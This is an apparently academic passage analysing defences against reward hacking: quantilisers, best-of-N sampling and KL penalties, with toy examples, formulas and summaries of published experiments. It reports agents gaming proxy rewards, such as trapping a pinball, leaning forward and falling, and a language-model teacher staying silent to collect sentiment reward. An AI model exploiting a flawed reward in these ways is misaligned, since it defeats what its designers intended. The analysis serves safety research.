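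The best $q$ depends on the hidden cost, which designers can't determine from the proxy. In the first table, proxy return rises in every row, even where true return collapses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this danger as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until a possibly sudden failure. It suggests setting $q$ to the reference policy's expected error divided by the error designers are willing to accept, which still requires the expected error as an input. An expected error of 0.11 and an acceptable error of 1.1 give $q = 0.1$.

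The next table shows how much the quantiliser's performance depends on that input. For each bound $k$ the designers might believe, it lists the $q$ with the highest guaranteed true return and the true return the quantiliser would actually earn.

| Believed bound $k$ | Best $q$ | Actual true return |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.006 | 0.001 | −100 |
| 0.006 to 0.106 | 0.1 | 2.96 |
| 0.106 to 0.406 | 0.3 | 2.99 |
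| 0.406 to 1.006 | 0.6 | 2.49 |
| Above 1.006 | 1 | 1.90 |

The correct value is 0.11. Designers who overestimate it tenfold end up copying the reference policy and lose about 1.1 of true return. If they underestimate it by a factor of 20, they always take E.

Testing the reference policy gives limited information about $k$. An engineer who finds no hidden cost in 500 decisions can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.6% of decisions have one. If the engineer also knows that no action has a hidden cost above 110, then $k$ is at most 0.66, and the recommended value in the table is $q = 0.6$. Without a known limit on the hidden cost of an action, no finite sample can bound $k$.

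The best cut-off has a simple formula in a model from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction $f$ of the states are corrupt, which means that the observed reward there can differ from the true one. The agent picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes there and stays. The model assumes that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all states pass this test. In the worst case, every corrupt state passes and has a true reward of 0, so the agent is guaranteed an average reward per step of

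$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{f}{1-\delta}\right)$$

Raising $\delta$ increases the reward in the honest states but may leave fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt f$, which guarantees a reward of $(1-\sqrt f)^2$. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent should accept observed rewards of at least 0.968, which guarantees it 0.94. But if the designers choose that cut-off and 1% of states turn out to be corrupt, the guarantee falls to 0.66, and at 3.2% it falls to zero.

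Everitt and colleagues tried this in 2017 on a grid of 25 tiles, one of them corrupt, for which the formula gives a cut-off of $\delta = 0.8$. With four goal tiles, just enough to satisfy the model's assumption, the agent averaged a true reward of 0.77, compared with 0.01 for Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. With one goal tile, the assumption failed and the agent averaged only 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.2, it averaged 0.38. The same two tiles pass both cut-offs, so the theory doesn't explain the difference, which presumably came from how the agents learned.

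Choosing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling is similarly difficult. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives an equation for the $n$ at which true reward peaks. Solving it requires knowing the true reward at every percentile of the proxy, and designers who knew that would have little need for the proxy.

More generally, an intermediate amount of optimisation can be best, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls "Goldilocks' Law". In the paper's model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy does worse than one that ignores the proxy, unless the designers specify the proxy with an astronomical amount of information. An agent that stays close enough to a prior distribution can do better than either.

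### When hidden rewards can be positive

So far we have assumed that the true reward is never higher than the proxy. Carey drops this assumption. He keeps the condition that the true reward falls short of the proxy by at most $k$ on average under the reference policy, and varies the limits on individual actions.

In his first case, the true reward of an action can exceed the proxy by at most $b$ and can fall short of it by any amount. The guarantee becomes

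$$\mathbb E_{Q_q}[R] \ge \mathbb E_{Q_q}[\tilde R] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,b$$

The extra term arises because hidden benefits in some actions can offset larger hidden costs in others when we average over the reference policy. The quantiliser may discard the actions with the benefits and keep the ones with the costs. A quantiliser still has the best guarantee of any policy, but the best $q$ may be 1. The two penalty terms sum to $-(k+b)/q$ plus a constant, so designers should choose $q$ as if the bound on the hidden cost were $k+b$. In the five-action example, quantilising has a better guarantee than copying the reference policy only if $b$ is below about 0.9.

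If the true reward can exceed the proxy by any amount but fall short of it by at most $c$, then either the maximiser or the reference policy has the best guarantee, as the previous section described. A quantiliser with $q = 0.3$ never takes A or B. If those two actions are far better than the proxy indicates, the reference policy's average can be acceptable even when C, D and E all fall short by the full $c$. The quantiliser then earns $3.35 - c$, while always taking E guarantees $10 - c$, so the quantiliser gives up proxy reward without gaining any protection.

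As printed, Carey's theorem for this case wrongly implies that no policy can guarantee more than the lower of the maximiser's and the reference policy's guarantees, which contradicts the theorem before it. The proof shows that a policy's guarantee is at most a weighted average of the two, and therefore at most the higher one, which is enough for his conclusion.

If an adversary can raise or lower true rewards without limit, only copying the reference policy has any guarantee. Every other policy takes some action more often than the reference policy does and another less often. The adversary can lower the reward of the first and raise that of the second without changing the reference policy's average. For example, lowering D's true reward by 100 and raising A's by 24.75 leaves that average the same. The quantiliser with $q = 0.3$ takes D 33% of the time and never takes A, so its average falls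 by 33. Changes ten times as large would lower it by 330, and the loss has no upper limit.

These results compare worst cases, so a policy without a guarantee can still do well. In Carey's experiments, quantilisers beat maximisers even in tasks where the theory gave no guarantee.

### Where a reference policy could come from

A reference policy is suitable if its expected hidden harm is low enough that designers could accept $1/q$ times as much. It does not have to be harmless or particularly good at the task. *Embedded Agency* compares random sampling to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, even if the person picking can't vouch for any particular apple.

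The usual proposal is for a quantiliser to choose from actions that a human might take. Carey argues that a good teacher may leave a requirement out of the stated reward but will respect it in the demonstrations. People looking for a cure for cancer, for instance, don't try to reduce cancer deaths by making another fatal disease more common, so MIRI reasons that a quantiliser would be less likely to do so, even if a badly specified goal gave that strategy a high score.

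But designers have only samples of human behaviour, so they would have to train a model to imitate it, as in supervised fine-tuning. The guarantee then limits harm relative to the model's behaviour rather than people's actual behaviour. Suppose the model gives E a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, and gives D a probability of 0.09. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ would then take E 10% of the time and earn −6.4 on average, the same as with a correct reference policy and $q = 0.01$. Such errors are hard to notice because they concern rare actions.

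Treating all options as equally likely avoids the need for human data, but the result depends on what counts as an option. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states. One is uncorrupted, with an observed and true reward just below 1, and the other is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One action leads to the uncorrupted state, and many lead to the corrupt one. A quantiliser that samples uniformly from the two states picks the uncorrupted one half the time, but one that samples uniformly from the best-scoring actions would almost always end up in the corrupt state, because nearly all of those actions lead there. Everitt and colleagues use the example to show that softmax, which favours actions with higher estimated value but keeps some randomness, fails for the same reason.

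Even a perfect model of human behaviour may be an unsuitable reference policy if ordinary actions have large benefits and large costs. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilisers behave poorly when the actions in the reference policy tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose the reference policy's hidden benefits and hidden costs both average 1,000, so that human behaviour looks harmless on average. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ could incur average costs of up to 10,000 while discarding every action that provides the benefits. Quantilising would then give no useful guarantee, because the hidden rewards would have no useful upper limit.

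## Do quantilisers work over many steps and in trained systems?

A quantiliser's guarantee carries over to a series of decisions only if the cap on density ratios applies to whatever causes the hidden harm. With $q = 0.1$, a quantiliser making a single decision makes no action more than 10 times as probable as it is under the reference policy. But an agent that quantilises each of $n$ decisions separately can make a whole sequence of actions up to $(1/q)^n$ times as probable, which is 10 billion times for $q = 0.1$ and $n = 10$.

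### Separate decisions and whole sequences

Suppose an agent faces the five-action decision ten times, and D means selling a large block of shares. One sale does no harm, but ten in a row crash the market. The reference policy takes D 9.9% of the time, so it sells ten times in a row about once in 11 billion runs. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ takes D 99% of the time and crashes the market in 90% of runs, although it stays within the cap in every decision.

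Repetition is much less dangerous if each decision has its own hidden cost that doesn't depend on the other decisions. Taylor considered this case in her 2016 paper. The one-step guarantee then applies to each cost, and the costs add up. The reference policy's hidden cost of 0.11 per decision comes to 1.1 over ten decisions, and the quantiliser's is at most 11, which is still 10 times as much.

An agent can also treat the whole sequence of decisions as one action and sample from the best-scoring tenth of the reference policy's sequences. The table compares the options over ten decisions.

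| Method | Proxy reward per decision | Highest density ratio of a sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the reference policy | 2.01 | 1 |
| Quantilise each decision with $q = 0.794$ | 2.27 | 10 |
| Quantilise the whole sequence with $q = 0.1$ | about 2.6 | 10 |
| Quantilise each decision with $q = 0.1$ | 4.06 | 10 billion |

If the hidden harms of separate actions add up, quantilising the whole sequence with $q = 0.1$ loses more than a third of the proxy reward and gives no better guarantee than quantilising each decision. But quantilising each decision with $q = 0.1$ gives almost no protection if the harm comes from a combination of actions.

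Even if the total cost is the sum of the costs at each step, quantilising each decision can make the increase in expected cost compound across steps when actions change the state. Suppose the agent can reach a dangerous state only by taking D ten times in a row, and each step in that state has a hidden cost of 1. Quantilising each decision makes the agent 10 billion times as likely to reach it.

### Capping the time spent in each state

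The remedy is to cap the density ratio of the occupancy measure instead of the action probabilities. We replace the unknown hidden cost with an unknown penalty $P(s) \ge 0$ on each state, and assume only that the penalty averages at most $k$ under the reference policy. Write $\mu_\pi(s)$ for the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. As in a single decision, the worst case puts the entire penalty on the state with the highest density ratio. The policy with the best guarantee therefore maximises

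$$J(\pi,R) - k\,\max_s \frac{\mu_\pi(s)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s)}$$

This objective depends only on the occupancy measure, and every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some stationary Markov policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state and don't change over time. So some best policy is stationary and Markov. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomise. It can also depend on where the process starts, because the starting state affects how much time the reference policy spends in each state.

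The problem is still a linear program. Its variables are the entries of the occupancy measure and a number $L$ that must be at least as large as every density ratio. The program maximises return minus $kL$ under the flow constraints. Standard methods solve linear programs in polynomial time, so this form of quantilising isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. But there is no simple rule such as sampling from the top tenth, because the flow constraints may make that distribution over states unachievable.

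In the earlier two-state example, suppose the reference policy moves from state 1 with probability 1/19 and then stays in state 2. It spends 5% of its discounted time in state 2 and has a return of 1.05. Moving at once raises that share to 50% and the return to 1.5, so the density ratio is 10. The guarantee is $1.5 - 10k$ for moving at once and $1.05 - k$ for copying the reference policy, so moving at once has the higher guarantee only if $k$ is below 0.05. A fixed cap of 5 on the density ratio would limit state 2 to 25% of discounted time, the same constraint as before, and the return to 1.25.

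The guarantee covers only harm that is represented in the states. In the share-selling example, the state would have to include the number of recent sales. The reference policy almost never reaches the state "ten sales in a row", so with a cap of 10, the agent would almost never reach it either. Designers also need to know the transition probabilities and how often the reference policy visits each state, including very rare ones. For large systems, they could only estimate these.

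### Choosing a state and staying there

The agent that Everitt and colleagues analysed in 2017 avoids the multiplication by quantilising only once, when it chooses the state where it will stay.

They first show that no agent can do well without assumptions about which rewards are corrupt. For any world with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a second world in which each true reward $r$ is replaced with $1 - r$. A suitable corruption makes the observed rewards the same in both worlds, so an agent behaves identically in both. Its average true rewards in the two worlds sum to 1, so it can't do well in both. From this they prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

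They therefore limit the number of corrupt states and assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach every state from every other and stay in any of them, and high-reward states are plentiful. Even so, two kinds of agent can come close to the maximum possible regret. One maximises observed reward. The other uses the observed rewards as evidence about the true ones and maximises its estimate of true reward. This second agent has no way to find out which states are corrupt, so it usually settles on one favourite state, which may be corrupt.

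With 1,000 states, of which two may be corrupt, both agents can have an average regret of 0.999 per step. For the quantiliser, the formula from the previous section gives a cut-off of about 0.955. At least 45 states pass it and at most two of them are corrupt, so the average regret is at most about 0.09. Choosing randomly among these states makes a corrupt one unlikely, but the quantiliser chooses only once, so in up to about 4.5% of runs it stays in a corrupt state forever.

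Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that agents outside toy problems usually can't stay in any state they like. They also describe how an agent can avoid needing randomness by learning about a state's reward while it is in another state, for example from a human evaluation. If at most $m$ states are corrupt and the agent can observe each state's reward from more than $2m$ states, most of the observations must be correct, so the agent can learn the true reward and maximise it.

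### Carey's experiments with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilisers in 2019 on three modified control tasks and games, each with a proxy that differs from the true reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the proxy maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 per step until the car finishes | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
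| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Duration of the run plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

He ranked the human demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the best-scoring fraction $q$ and trained a neural network to imitate them. He tried values of $q$ from 0.5 to 0.01. He compared the resulting networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy.

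The quantilisers earned more true reward than the proxy maximisers in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ also did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger $q$ were not much better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, although the abstract says that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

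Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the theory provides a guarantee, because trapping the ball can only lower the true reward. But the guarantee only limits hidden harm. A quantiliser can beat imitation only if the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward also have above-average true reward. This was the case in Hopper, where leaning forward was correlated with good performance among human players. In Mountain Car, reducing $q$ raised the proxy reward, but the quantilisers still did worse than imitation. Players who spend longer on the right-hand side before finishing may collect more proxy reward and less true reward.

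In Video Pinball, reducing $q$ had no clear effect even on the proxy reward, so the problem may be in the training. With $q = 0.01$, the network learns from about four demonstrations in Video Pinball and nine in Mountain Car, compared with 38 in Hopper. Carey notes that the quantilisers can fall short of the guarantee because they have only samples from the reference policy and their behaviour only approximates the intended distribution.

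The training method also affects what the guarantee covers. Keeping the top tenth of demonstrations makes no complete run more than 10 times as probable as under the reference policy. A network that learns which action to take in each state can combine parts of different runs, so it may exceed that limit for some runs. With unlimited data and perfect imitation, it would still visit each state as often as the selected demonstrations do. Harm that adds up over states would then stay within 10 times that of the reference policy, but harm from particular sequences might not.

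### Best-of-N sampling in language models

Quantilising a language model token by token at $q = 0.1$ could make a 100-token response up to $10^{100}$ times as probable. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ responses, treats the whole response as one action, so no response becomes more than $N$ times as probable. But using best-of-10 at each step of a 20-step task can still make a whole sequence up to $10^{20}$ times as probable.

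Best-of-N uses its cap less efficiently than a quantiliser. Rank the reference model's responses by proxy reward and let $u$ be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For responses without ties, best-of-N multiplies the reference probability by

$$N u^{N-1}$$

Best-of-10 multiplies a response's probability by 10 at the very top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ multiplies the probability of everything in the top tenth by 10. Its average response is at the 95th percentile, compared with the 91st for best-of-10. Best-of-N needs $N = 19$ to match that average, which nearly doubles the upper bound on hidden harm.

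Increasing $N$ also loosens the cap. The table applies best-of-N to the five-action example.

| $N$ | Probability of E | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.01 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.57 | −5.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.79 | −61.8 |

### Measurements as N grows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found the same rise and fall in real language models. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, they used a learned reward model to choose among $N$ answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As $N$ grew, accuracy rose above the reference model's and then declined, while the proxy reward of the chosen answers remained high. Accuracy directly measures true reward here because the problems have known answers.

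They also prove a limit on what any method can achieve from samples and proxy rewards. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the proxy under the reference model, and let $C$ be the average density ratio of the better policy that designers would like to match. For any method, there are cases in which it falls short of that policy by at least

$$\tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

The result holds for $C \geq 16$. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shortfall can be at least 0.25. Designers can lower this limit with a more accurate proxy or a reference model that produces good responses more often, but a better way of choosing among responses can't remove it.

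Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ can achieve the best possible guarantee if the better policy's density ratio has an upper limit, but not if only the average ratio is limited. Huang and colleagues propose a method that penalises chi-squared divergence and prove that its performance doesn't decline as $N$ grows. On GSM8K, the method's proxy reward stopped rising beyond a certain $N$, and its accuracy did not fall.

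In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues report two experiments. In the first, they generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they gave worse responses higher proxy scores. True reward peaked and then declined as $N$ grew. This confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs, because they built the error into the proxy.

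For a fixed $N$, developers can reduce the damage by choosing among the $N$ responses at random, giving higher probabilities to responses with higher proxy rewards. When the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of responses, a well-tuned version of this method achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from $N \approx 50$ onwards.

The second experiment used learned proxies. Khalaf and colleagues treated an established reward model as the true reward, used it to label between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of responses, and trained small reward models on those labels. In some runs, they flipped or otherwise corrupted 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. With others, it fell from the start, so the best choice was not to optimise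 at all. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxies had 44 million, far fewer than current systems have, and the "true" reward was itself a learned model of human preferences.

The paper also states a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, its expected value switches between rising and falling at most once as $N$ grows. The theorem is too general. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-N then gives an expected true reward of 0.63 at $N = 3$, 0.29 at $N = 25$ and 0.95 at $N = 300$. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if true reward switches between rising and falling at most once as proxy reward increases. Without that condition, a developer who finds a peak can't assume that it is the highest one.

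### A quantiliser for language models

Best-of-N loosens its cap as $N$ grows because one number controls both how many responses the model draws and how strongly it selects among them. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, separate the two. For proxy rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, they choose the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\tilde R] - R_{\max}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - M,\ 0\right)$$

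The penalty is zero as long as every density ratio is at most $M$. Above the cap, each unit of probability adds $R_{\max}$ to the penalty. Moving that unit from another response raises the proxy return by at most $R_{\max}$, so exceeding the cap never improves the objective. The optimum is the reference policy conditioned on scoring above a threshold that the reference policy exceeds with probability $1/M$. This is a quantiliser with $q = 1/M$, although the paper doesn't cite Taylor's work.

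A developer can approximate a quantiliser by drawing $N$ responses and picking one at random from the best $N/M$, rounded up. If $N$ is at most $M$, this is ordinary best-of-N. With $M = 10$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the developer picks from the top 100. In the five-action example, the probability of E is then 1% and the true return is about 2.9, compared with −61.8 for best-of-1,000.

Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the probability that a response has a higher true reward than a random response from the reference model, with ties counting as half. They argue that this suits language models because people usually compare responses rather than score them. Their measure of proxy error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, is roughly the probability that the proxy and the true reward rank two random reference responses differently.

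Their proof leads to a simple guarantee for the quantiliser. Judged by the proxy, its win rate is $1 - 1/(2M)$ if there are no ties. Because no response is more than $M$ times as probable as before, disagreements between proxy and true reward can lower this by at most $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$:

$$\text{true win rate} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{2M} - M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$$

If the two rewards disagree on 1% of pairs, $M = 10$ guarantees a win rate of 85%, and the best choice, $M \approx 7$, guarantees about 86%. If they disagree on more than 12.5% of pairs, no $M$ guarantees more than 50%, the reference model's win rate against itself.

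Sriraman and Block also prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor, and that the chi-squared method can do much worse. Their paper contains no experiments, but they say that in experiments by Huang and colleagues, who included Block, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the chi-squared method or needed fewer samples. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method where developers can tune $N$, since the quantiliser requires them to tune $M$ instead.

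A disastrous response lowers the win rate no more than a slightly worse one does. In the five-action example, the proxy and the true reward disagree on only 0.2% of pairs, all of them involving E. The quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ has a true win rate of 86% against the reference policy, but its average true reward is −6.4. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ doesn't limit the loss in expected true reward.

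## When does a penalty for leaving the original model prevent reward hacking?

A KL penalty prevents reward hacking when the reference policy almost never takes the actions that the proxy overrates, and the proxy's error on those actions is small relative to the strength of the penalty. The size of the error matters because the penalty grows only logarithmically with an action's rarity. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, an action that is a thousand times rarer than another under the reference policy needs only $6.9\beta$ of extra proxy reward to become equally likely.

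### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

For a single decision, such as a response to a prompt, developers maximise

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\tilde R(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\tilde R(a)/\beta}$$

To check this, we can substitute $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\tilde R/\beta} = Z\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) trace this "tilted distribution" to information theory from the 1960s and 1970s in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, and note that it achieves the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence.

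The exponential is always positive, so the optimal policy gives positive probability to exactly the actions that the reference policy does. It is therefore a corner only if the reference policy is one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that a model trained with this penalty can't collapse to a deterministic policy. This is only formally true, because a probability can be positive but negligible. The table applies the formula to the five-action example, where E has a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −100.

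| $\beta$ | Probability of E | KL divergence | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.13% | 0.0004 | 2.04 | 1.899 |
| 8 | 0.27% | 0.009 | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 0.71% | 0.04 | 2.32 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.26 | 2.89 | −2.1 |
| 1 | 63% | 3.9 | 7.47 | −62.3 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 6.9 | 9.99 | −99.9 |

The reference policy earns a true return of 1.896. No value of $\beta$ improves on that by more than about 0.003, and even $\beta = 8$ makes the policy slightly worse. A quantiliser with $q = 0.3$ earns 2.99 with the same reference policy and proxy.

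### Why a cap on density ratios does better

The KL penalty does worse here because its policy depends on the size of the proxy's error. The formula multiplies E's reference probability by a factor $e^{6/\beta}$ times as large as the factor for D, which is about 20 times at $\beta = 2$. A quantiliser that keeps both actions in full multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

Developers using a KL penalty would need $\beta \approx 1.66$ to match the quantiliser's proxy return of 3.35 at $q = 0.3$. Their policy would take E about 9% of the time, compared with 0.33% for the quantiliser, and its true return would be −6.9. Yet it would be closer to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 0.52 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) against the quantiliser's 1.20.

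The more dangerous policy is therefore closer to the original model by KL divergence. KL divergence weights each action by its new probability, so making a very rare action somewhat less rare adds very little to the total. At $\beta = 8$, E is 2.7 times as probable as before, but the policy has moved by only 0.009 nats. Most of the quantiliser's divergence comes from dropping A and B, which is harmless. A chi-squared penalty would penalise the change in E more heavily.

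If the proxy reward is bounded, a KL penalty does cap the density ratio. When the highest and lowest proxy rewards differ by $g$, no density ratio in the optimal policy exceeds $e^{g/\beta}$. In the example $g = 9$, so guaranteeing a cap of 10 requires $\beta$ of at least 3.9. At $\beta = 3.9$ the true return is about 1.5, compared with 2.96 for a quantiliser with the same cap.

There is also a general condition for the penalty to work. If $e(a)$ is again the proxy's error, the inequality that limited the adversary's damage earlier also gives, for any policy,

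$$J(\pi,R) \ \ge\ J(\pi,\tilde R) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,e(a)/\beta}\right]$$

Training maximises the first two terms on the right. The last term is a fixed allowance for the proxy's errors, and the guarantee is useful only if this allowance is small. In the five-action example, the allowance is 96 at $\beta = 2$ and falls below 1 only when $\beta$ is above about 31. At such values of $\beta$, the optimal policy is almost identical to the reference policy.

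### Proxy errors with heavy tails

For some proxies, this allowance is infinite at every $\beta$. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a score $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target, however high, some policy has an average proxy reward above it and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like.

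Their proof raises the probability of scoring above some high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, and otherwise keeps the proportions of the reference policy. If $p_t$ was the original probability of such a score, the average proxy reward rises by about $c$ or more, for a KL divergence of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{p_t}$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so this cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

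Suppose scores above one million have a reference probability of $10^{-12}$. Raising that probability to 0.001 adds about 1,000 to the average proxy reward and about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. This change increases the penalised objective unless $\beta$ is above roughly 50,000. If the same tail continues, scores above one billion have a reference probability of $10^{-18}$. Raising that probability to 0.001 adds about a million to the average proxy reward and only 0.034 nats to the divergence. For any $\beta$, a high enough threshold makes the gain in reward exceed the penalty by any desired amount, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

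If the true reward has light tails, a small KL divergence can change its average only slightly. Kwa and colleagues use this to show that the proxy return can grow without limit while the true return approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the training achieves nothing rather than doing damage. Training can do damage if harm has a heavy tail too. If every response that scored above one million also did a million units of harm, the 0.02-nat change would lower the average true reward by about 1,000.

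Kwa and colleagues find a similar weakness in keeping only responses that score above a threshold, as a quantiliser does. When the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the gain in true reward vanishes as the threshold rises, because the highest scores almost always come from extreme errors instead of good responses. The quantiliser's limit on expected harm still holds, but quantilising brings little improvement in true reward.

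The results are more favourable with light tails. If the error is independent of the true reward, both are light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true return without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for true rewards outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet almost all very high scores come from responses whose true reward is at most 1. The paper gives the limiting average true reward as 0. It is actually 1, because responses near the top of that range need a smaller error to reach a very high score, but the true reward still stops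 growing.

The rewards in the five-action example have no tail, since none exceeds 10. The KL penalty still fails because the highest-scoring action is also the worst.

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia-1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, though Starling's result on random tokens was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, a much smaller gain relative to the divergence than in the heavy-tailed example.

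This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also don't rule out errors that depend on the true reward. Other researchers had found that true reward fell when they optimised small reward models hard, and Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains the fall. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason training on imperfect reward models has worked so far.

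Developers can rule out heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range. But if the true reward has a heavy tail, the clipped reward misrepresents it. A stock-trading system with clipped rewards, for example, would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Reference policies that imitate people

In the five-action example, the KL penalty would work well if the reference policy never took E. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy would then earn a true return of 3.08 instead of −62.3. But a language model's reference policy usually imitates human behaviour, and it can give a small probability to things people never do.

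Suppose people never take E and otherwise choose as in the example. An imitator that takes E with probability 0.001 is almost perfect by the usual standard, because the KL divergence from the people's behaviour to the imitator's is only 0.001 nats. That divergence averages over what people do, so actions that only the imitator takes have little effect on it. A policy trained with the imitator as its reference can then make E common.

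Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, note that KL divergence offers no protection here because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality. The new policy and the people's behaviour can both be close to the imitator while the divergence from the new policy to the people's behaviour is infinite.

They also prove that the problem persists for an ideal imitator with a great deal of data. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit. The proof works as follows:

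1. Take any hypothesis about people's behaviour and any event that has not yet happened.
2. Form a second hypothesis, in which people behave as in the first until the event occurs and maximise the proxy reward afterwards. The program for it is longer by some number of bits $\Delta$.
3. Until the event occurs, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights.
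4. After the event, the imitator therefore gives near-optimal behaviour at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of its weight. A policy can switch to that behaviour at a KL cost of at most about $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats.

The penalty is small when the proxy reward and the event are simple to describe. The agent also incurs it only once, however long it then maximises the proxy. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this process is extremely slow. They compare it to the development of self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

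The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody could build, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real language model in 2024. The agent played a teacher, and Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, played a student. The agent's reward was a separate model's score of how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the reference policy. The agent had a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence for a whole conversation of 256 tokens, instead of a penalty.

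With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Silence takes few tokens, so the agent could fit in more replies. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agent followed the same strategy less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

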